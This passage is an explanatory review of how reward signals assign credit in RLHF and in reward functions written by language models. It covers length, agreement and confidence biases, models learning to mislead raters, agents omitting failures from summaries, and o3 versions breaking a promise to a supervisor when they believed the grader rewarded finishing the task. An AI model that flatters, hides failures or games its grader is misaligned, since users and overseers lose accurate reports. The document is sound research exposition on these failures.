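A thumbs-up applies to a whole answer, so the training algorithm has to infer which features of the answer earned it. Suppose an answer's average approval starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.3 if it contains sound advice and by 0.2 if it opens with praise. A model writes four answers to one prompt, one for each combination of these two features.

| Answer | Approval | Credit (approval minus the group's average) |
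|---|---|---|
| Sound advice, with praise | 1.0 | +0.25 |
| Sound advice, no praise | 0.8 | +0.05 |
| Poor advice, with praise | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| Poor advice, no praise | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Sound advice correctly earns the most credit. But answers with praise average +0.10 and answers without it average −0.10, so the model also learns to praise, even though the praise helped nobody.

The problem grows as the model improves. Once every answer contains sound advice, every score is either 1.0 or 0.8, and praise accounts for the whole difference. If half the answers contain praise, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns the credits into +1 and −1, which gives the model a strong training signal based entirely on flattery.

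Approval added equally to every answer cancels out here, whereas agents taught by live trainers could accumulate praise over many steps. Approval does harm when it depends on a feature other than quality, and researchers have measured this dependence for length, agreement and confidence.

### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained language models with PPO on three sets of comparisons: people's choices between answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers from a website, and automatically labelled conversations. To see how much of the improvement came from length, they grouped answers by length and measured the gain in reward within each group.

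| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100, then 230 | 203, then 257 | 59, then 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

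On general questions, nearly all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. A crude reward for approaching a target length did about as well as the learned reward on all three sets. Language models judged these comparisons, and they may favor longer answers themselves. However, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on general questions, so training for length must have changed the answers in other ways too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for straying from the starting model kept the trained model from padding its answers with repetition and pushed it towards fuller descriptions.

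People only slightly preferred longer answers to general questions, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned mostly from a small number of easy comparisons, in which the longer answer usually won. Training a reward model can therefore greatly amplify a weak bias in the data.

### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

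To find out whether human preferences encourage this, they analyzed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 described each pair using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from these descriptions. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs. Any one feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, but being truthful also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

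The bias was much larger when the truth was hard to check. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote replies that agreed with or corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error higher than the persuasive reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

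ChatGPT's users probably have more reason to favour agreement than these crowdworkers did, because the users rate replies about their own beliefs and plans, while the crowdworkers were judging someone else's mistake.

Sycophancy also has causes other than human preferences. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before it was trained against its reward model, although some kinds of sycophancy increased during that training, such as giving kinder feedback on writing that the user liked. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examines the training stages separately in 13 versions of openly available models. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before the models were trained to act as assistants, and present in every version afterwards. When the user named an alternative answer, most of these assistants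 gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The later stages include imitation of example conversations as well as training on preferences, so this result does not show that raters are the only cause.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, and they point out that existing studies also do not evaluate how people perceive the answers. A polite concession and an insincere one may therefore get the same score on such tests.

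### Confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) begins by examining which faults affect the overall rating people give a text. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5, and another group marked ten types of error in them. Most of the texts were written by language models. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they take more effort to notice.

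They then gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers judged the resulting texts, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, and more of them in assertive texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers reported more.

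When Hosking and colleagues asked directly about factual errors, tone still swayed the judgments. This complicates the idea of replacing overall ratings with marks for specific faults, as Wu and colleagues did. Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, although good answers may simply sound more assertive. Weak evidence also suggests that training on preferences adds to the effect. Llama 2, which was trained on many human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores.

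### Convincing without being correct

If training on approval rewards everything that makes an answer look right, it might raise approval without raising accuracy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

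The researchers trained the question-answering model against two different reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

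| | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the models' accuracy. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

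Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code behind these numbers and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment and repeated it, they found no evidence for the original claim. The table is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training increases the problem, although the incentive to mislead still exists whenever a wrong answer can win approval.

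### What the rater does not see

Even a careful and unbiased rater can reward the wrong behaviour if part of it is hidden. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang et al., 2024) studies this case in theory. According to the summary of that work in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025), training an assistant on feedback from people who can't fully observe its actions could teach it to deceive.

Suppose an agent reorganises a company's files and writes a summary, and the rater reads only the summary. The job fails 30% of the time. The rater approves any summary that reports no errors and rejects the rest. An agent that reports every failure is approved 70% of the time, while one that omits failures is always approved. Training therefore gives positive credit to the omission. The agent can also win approval with visible but unnecessary work, such as a long list of checks, even if the time would have been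 better spent on the files.

A suspicious rater could discount clean summaries, but would then also discount the honest ones. As with the server transcripts, the remedy is to give the rater more information, such as the files themselves or a log that the agent can't edit.

### Rating before the consequences

Other facts are hidden because they have not happened yet. A user who has just received advice can only guess how it will turn out, and the advice influences that guess. Liang and colleagues studied this with a shopping assistant that knows the features of three products and advises a customer who doesn't.

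In the experiments, buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer and buying an unsuitable product is worth −1. A suitable product is worth up to 1, depending on how much the customer overpaid. Suppose a television has a 20% chance of having the 8K screen the customer needs, and would be worth 0.8 if it does. Its true expected worth is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.64, so the customer shouldn't buy it. If the assistant claims that the screen is 8K and the customer becomes 90% sure of it, the television seems to be worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.62. An immediate rating rewards the assistant for raising the customer's estimate.

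Their remedy is to collect the rating after a simulated outcome. A language model plays the customer, decides whether to buy, learns whether the product met the requirement, and only then rates the assistant. The simulation may be inaccurate, but its outcome depends on information that the assistant's claims can't alter, so exaggerating no longer improves the rating.

When assistants were trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training, but the true value of their purchases fell below 0. Both rose when customers gave their ratings after the outcome. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the two kinds of trained assistant.

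| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True worth of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows how a product trial can go wrong. A company that asked for ratings at the end of each conversation would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants.

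People took part only in this final test. The training feedback came from a language model, and the assistant's replies in the test were written in advance. Whether a television has a certain screen is also unusually easy to simulate. Many of GPT-4o's users wanted personal advice, whose effects may take months to appear and depend on a lot of information a simulator doesn't have. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction uses real outcomes to address the same fault, but it brings back the original credit assignment problem, because if a user is unhappy three months later, someone still has to work out which of hundreds of answers contributed.

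### Correcting the reward

The narrowest corrections target one known bias. Singhal and colleagues tried several corrections for length bias, and none worked on all three datasets. The best result came from discarding comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On technical questions, this cut the average answer from 257 tokens to 148, and the judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. On general questions, the reward model then predicted only 52.6% of people's choices, barely better than guessing. On the conversation dataset, scores still followed length almost as closely as before. Subtracting a penalty for length made training fail on two of the three datasets. Even a perfect correction for length would leave the biases toward agreement and confidence in place, and it might penalise answers that need to be long.

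A simple way to reduce a reward model's bias towards agreement is to change its input. Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored it. Answers chosen this way were less sycophantic than those chosen with the ordinary reward model. The method still fell well short of a perfect judge, because the request doesn't help when the reward model can't identify the truthful answer.

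Another approach is to model each rater separately, so that one person's weakness for flattery doesn't count as everyone's opinion. Suppose rater i's score for an answer is

q + b_i × f,

where q is the answer's quality, f is how flattering it is, and b_i is that rater's taste for flattery. Scores from many raters can show that one has a larger b than another. They can't show how large the tastes are overall. Adding 0.2 to every b_i and subtracting 0.2 × f from q leaves every score the same, so flattery that everyone likes looks exactly like quality. Separating the two takes outside evidence, such as answers whose correctness someone has checked.

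AI critics can supply some of that evidence by pointing out possible errors before a person gives a rating. This could help with false claims that people lack the time or knowledge to check. But Wen and colleagues note that most research on such assistance has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here. A critic also can't report an action it wasn't shown or a consequence that hasn't happened yet. If its training rewarded critiques that people found convincing, it may have learned the same faults.

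### Learning what the grader wants

All of these corrections change the grader, the person or program that scores the answers. That works well if a model has learned which kinds of answer score highly. A model might instead learn to infer its grader's criteria and meet them. It would then adapt to a corrected grader, but perhaps only where it predicted that this grader would score its answers.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. A model that serves its users behaves the same way as one that serves its grader whenever the same behavior would satisfy both. The researchers therefore gave the model false beliefs under which satisfying users and satisfying the grader required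 different behavior.

They trained one copy of a version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which described graders as rewarding double quotation marks in code and users as preferring single ones. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. The measure was

how often the model used double marks when the grader wanted them − how often it used them when the users wanted them.

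A positive result means that the model sided with the grader. The model's preference for the grader, averaged over three such matters of style and 14 coding tests, grew over the run, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other.

Another experiment tested the model's honesty by requiring it to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then giving it a task it could complete only with that tool.

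| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was therefore very honest when it believed that honesty earned reward, and mostly dishonest when it believed that dishonesty did.

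The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the model did not always recall the invented beliefs when they were relevant. The grader in the documents was an automated program, so Højmark and colleagues do not show that training on human approval has the same effect. If it does, the sycophancy tests that OpenAI added after April 2025 could catch a model that flatters habitually but might miss one that stops flattering when it recognises a test.

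## Reward functions written by a language model (Eureka, 2023, and its successors)

Robots that train in a simulator mostly learn from a reward function, a short program that turns the robot's positions and speeds into a number at every step. Experts usually write it by hand. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write it. Later work similarly used a general-purpose model to write the intermediate rewards for mining a diamond. If this works, nobody has to rate actions or compare clips, and the agent still gets a reward at every step.

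Eureka repeats three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the program can measure, such as the positions of the fingertips. It writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. PPO trains a policy on each candidate. The program scores every policy with a success measure, F, which the designers of the task wrote.
3. GPT-4 receives the candidate whose policy scored highest, along with a record of the training, and writes 16 revised versions.

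One search lasts five rounds of 16 reward functions each, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task. That makes 400 trained policies per task, or slightly fewer if some of the code fails to run. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

### How the written terms assign credit

Suppose a robot hand has to turn a cube to a target orientation, and F is 1 when the cube gets there and 0 otherwise. GPT-4 might write this (invented) reward for each step:

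reward = near + 4 × turned − fast.

Here "near" rises from 0 to 1 as the fingertips approach the cube, "turned" rises from 0 to 1 as the cube approaches the target, and "fast" is 1 if the cube is spinning out of control.

| Moment | near | turned | fast | Reward | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers far from the cube | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Fingers touch the cube | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cube half turned | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
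| Cube flung towards the target | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Cube at the target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

F gives the hand no reward until the last row. The reward function written by the language model rewards the hand for reaching the cube, before the cube has turned, and gives less reward for flinging the cube than for carefully turning it halfway.

However, the agent adds these numbers up, and the shaping theorem does not apply to them. If the episode ends when the cube reaches the target, finishing gives a reward of 5 once, while holding the cube half turned gives 3 at every step, so two steps of stalling give a higher total reward than finishing. A language model can easily write such a reward, but the search will usually reject it because a hand that stalls scores 0 on F. Eureka tests the behaviour a reward produces rather than proving that the reward is sound.

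A score of 0 still doesn't show which term was at fault. Ma and colleagues write that the success measure itself "lacks in credit assignment", so they also record the value of every term throughout training. If "near" climbs to 1 while "turned" stays at 0.02, the hand has learned to reach the cube but is getting almost no signal about turning it. They instruct GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or drop a term that hardly changes. Without this record, average scores on the nine general robot tasks fell by 28.6%.

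### Comparison with experts

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 simulated robots. Nine were general tasks such as running or opening a cabinet, and 20 required a pair of robot hands. They compared Eureka's reward functions with the ones supplied with the tasks, which reinforcement learning researchers had written. They report that Eureka's outperformed these on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since in the detailed results they describe Eureka as matching or beating the researchers' functions on all nine general tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

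The experts had an advantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to suit their rewards. But Eureka also had one, because it chose among hundreds of candidates using the same F that was later used to compare the rewards, whereas each expert reward was a single finished function. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward, so luck in one training run can't explain the result.

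Most of the generated rewards correlated little with the experts' rewards, and the correlation was weaker on harder tasks. When the search started from an expert's reward, the resulting reward beat both the expert's and the one Eureka wrote from scratch on every task tested. Ma and colleagues suspect that people know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. With training split into stages, Eureka's rewards also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen, which the researchers had not seen done before.

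### Where the success measure comes from

All of these results depend on F. For the cabinet, F checks whether the door has opened past a fixed point. For a humanoid told to run as fast as possible, F is the distance it covers, so a policy can score well even with a gait that people would find alarming.

Ma and colleagues therefore tried replacing the automatic record with people's comments. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round for the running humanoid, and the researchers described in everyday language what they disliked about the result. Twenty students from outside the project then watched the final runner beside the one trained with the best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the runner shaped by comments, although it was slower. On this one task, people supplied something that F had left out, using a few sentences instead of hundreds of comparisons.

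*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes another check, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. It warns that the result may be misleading if the person's stated preferences differ from what they really believe.

### People who design rewards by trial and error

The expert rewards are a fairly undemanding standard. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had also found trial and error in all eight self-driving publications whose authors described their design process.

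To study the consequences, Booth and colleagues used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gets thirsty at random and can't eat while thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A designer only has to choose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by score, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One function averaged a total of about 12,600 points over training at 0.99 and about 94,300 at 0.8. Switching between learning algorithms changed the ranking nearly as much. A designer who tunes a reward function against one algorithm may therefore be fitting it to that algorithm,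 which Booth and colleagues call *overfitting*.

They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could. Participants tried about four reward functions each. Of the 22 who tried more than one reward function and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning they had tried and rejected one that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

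Many of the rewards also described the wrong task. The best policy was correct for 25 of the 30 final choices when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step, even though the values look sensible as a ranking of the four situations.

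Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by asking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that the agent would add the numbers up. Untrained people made the same mistake when they praised a virtual dog for every step along the path, so expertise evidently does little to prevent it. The task's own score would have worked well as a reward, but 97% of the participants added something to it.

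Eureka's search would reject the reward for endless drinking if F included the layouts with opposite corners. But it may overfit more than people do, because it tries up to 400 rewards against one algorithm, whereas Booth's participants tried four. Ma and colleagues trained all their final policies with the same algorithm and settings, so their results don't show whether the rewards would work with a different one.

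### AI labels in place of human ones

Nobody can write F for a good summary or a helpful reply. For these tasks, the automatic method still trains a reward model on comparisons, but a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one chat model on human comparisons and another on comparisons made by PaLM 2, a Google language model, and had people judge the results.

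To label a pair of answers, PaLM 2 first generated a rationale and then completed the phrase "Preferred Response=" with 1 or 2. The researchers used the probabilities of the two digits as the label, so a close pair could be labelled 0.6 to 0.4. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results because the model had a bias towards one position. The largest version picked the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, and the smallest on 56%.

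| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| Estimated cost of one label | $0.67 | $0.06 |

When people compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful replies. Both models wrote longer summaries than the starting model. Correcting for length cut their win rates against the starting model to about 60%, but the two remained roughly equal.

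The cost estimates are rougher than the quality comparison. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4's 2023 prices for the model, although PaLM 2 did the labelling, and a commercial rate of about 11 cents per 50 words for human labelling. They left out the cost of training raters and setting up the model. At these rates, labelling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $62,000 with people and $5,500 with a model.

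The AI labels did surprisingly well, given that they produced less accurate reward models. On summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted 74.2% of new human choices, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. On helpful replies, the gap was wider, at 67.8% to 76.0%. Lee and colleagues conclude that this kind of accuracy poorly predicts how useful a reward model will be in training. PaLM 2 itself agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, slightly more than the 73–77% rate at which people agree with one another, but the test used only pairs where the human rater had been confident.

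Credit assignment was no better than before, because the last token received the reward model's whole score. Lee and colleagues left finer credit assignment from AI feedback to future work. Later research took up the idea by using language models to judge individual steps of mathematical solutions.

Another experiment dropped the reward model and had the small version of PaLM 2 score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those produced by training with a reward model built from the same small model's comparisons. Direct scoring avoids a reward model that goes out of date as the chat model changes, but it requires a call to the scoring model for every answer.

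Adding AI labels to human ones brought no improvement. A 2026 statistical review titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes newer work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones. A textbook with the same title adds that AI feedback has since spread from comparisons to rubrics, which extend this training to tasks without checkable answers.

### What a label costs now

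The 2023 price gap is badly out of date. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year. A 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

The price measurements did not cover preference labels, so any figure for those is a guess. The price of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time, at about 4.7-fold a year after two years. Even at that slower rate, a 6-cent label would cost about 0.06 cents after three years, and the 92,000 summary comparisons would cost about $53. At 13-fold a year, the comparisons would cost less than $3.

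The price of human labour has not fallen in the same way, so cost alone now rarely justifies using people for routine comparisons. Eureka gains less from cheaper language models because most of its computation goes into training policies in the simulator, and Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing power. Lower prices also don't reduce the biases shared by labels from a single model. Lee and colleagues could cancel the position bias by swapping the answers only because they knew about it. They still recommend trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

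### Judging robots by sight

AI labels can also replace F for robots. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) gives a vision-language model two images of the robot's surroundings and a description of the goal. The model writes a comparison of the images, then labels the one closer to the goal. A reward model learns from these labels, as in the 2017 work on clips. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses ratings instead of comparisons and reports that this makes more efficient use of the model's feedback, including on real robot arms.

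A pair of still images is easier to judge than a pair of clips, and each judgment applies to one moment instead of dozens. But an image that looks close to success shows a promising state, which may not itself be rewarding. A reward model trained on these judgments may learn something closer to value than to reward, and Marklund and colleagues showed that mixing the two can keep an agent waiting just short of its goal. Still images also can't show speed or force.

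### Testing the judges against each other

By October 2026, Eureka had enough successors for a systematic comparison. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) rebuilt 14 published methods in one framework and ran six of them with equal amounts of policy training. Most of the six performed about equally well. Of the 30 design choices that the researchers tested separately, only four clearly helped, and these were simple, such as summarising the feedback for the language model. Later rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because they mostly adjusted the weights of existing reward terms.

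The researchers then combined several simple choices into two new methods that differ only in how they rank the candidates. ERA-S uses the reward supplied with each task, and ERA-U uses a vision-language model's rating of how far the robot completed it. Over 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second among all the methods tested. Ratings based only on the robot's behaviour can therefore come close to a written success measure, at least when the written measure is also used to compare the methods.

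To check whether that measure was reliable, two of the researchers watched the trained robots and rated how well they had done the task. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button, their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the official scores. The correlation was 0.36 on a set of care tasks, such as bathing a patient, and 0.26 on a set of humanoid tasks. Nine policies for walking or crawling earned at least 75% of the official reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and both had helped to build the methods, but some failures are clear without their ratings. A hand-scripted robot that hopped along facing backwards earned about as much as those nine. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

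Automatic rewards are therefore most clearly better on tasks like the button, where a simulator can measure success exactly and few people care how the arm gets there. The same is true of mathematics problems with checkable answers. AI labels are attractive for summaries and ordinary helpfulness because they did as well as crowdworkers' labels for a small fraction of the price. On the care tasks, neither the written measure nor the visual judge is reliable enough to do without people. People watching a video can't see the force on the patient's arm either, so the judge needs the force reading as well as the picture.

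The more candidate rewards a search tries, the more likely it is to select one that exploits a flaw in the measure. Suppose one candidate in 100 produces behaviour that gets a top score it doesn't deserve. A search through four candidates has about a 4% chance of including such a reward, and a search through 400 has a 98% chance. The search will then select that reward because it looks best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts that the gap between scores and natural behaviour will widen as the methods get stronger, unless the objective or the feedback includes naturalness. The paper also reports that its visual judge had been scoring clips that didn't show the outcome because the camera's view was blocked, and that some of the task descriptions were wrong. The researchers discovered the blocked views by watching the clips themselves.
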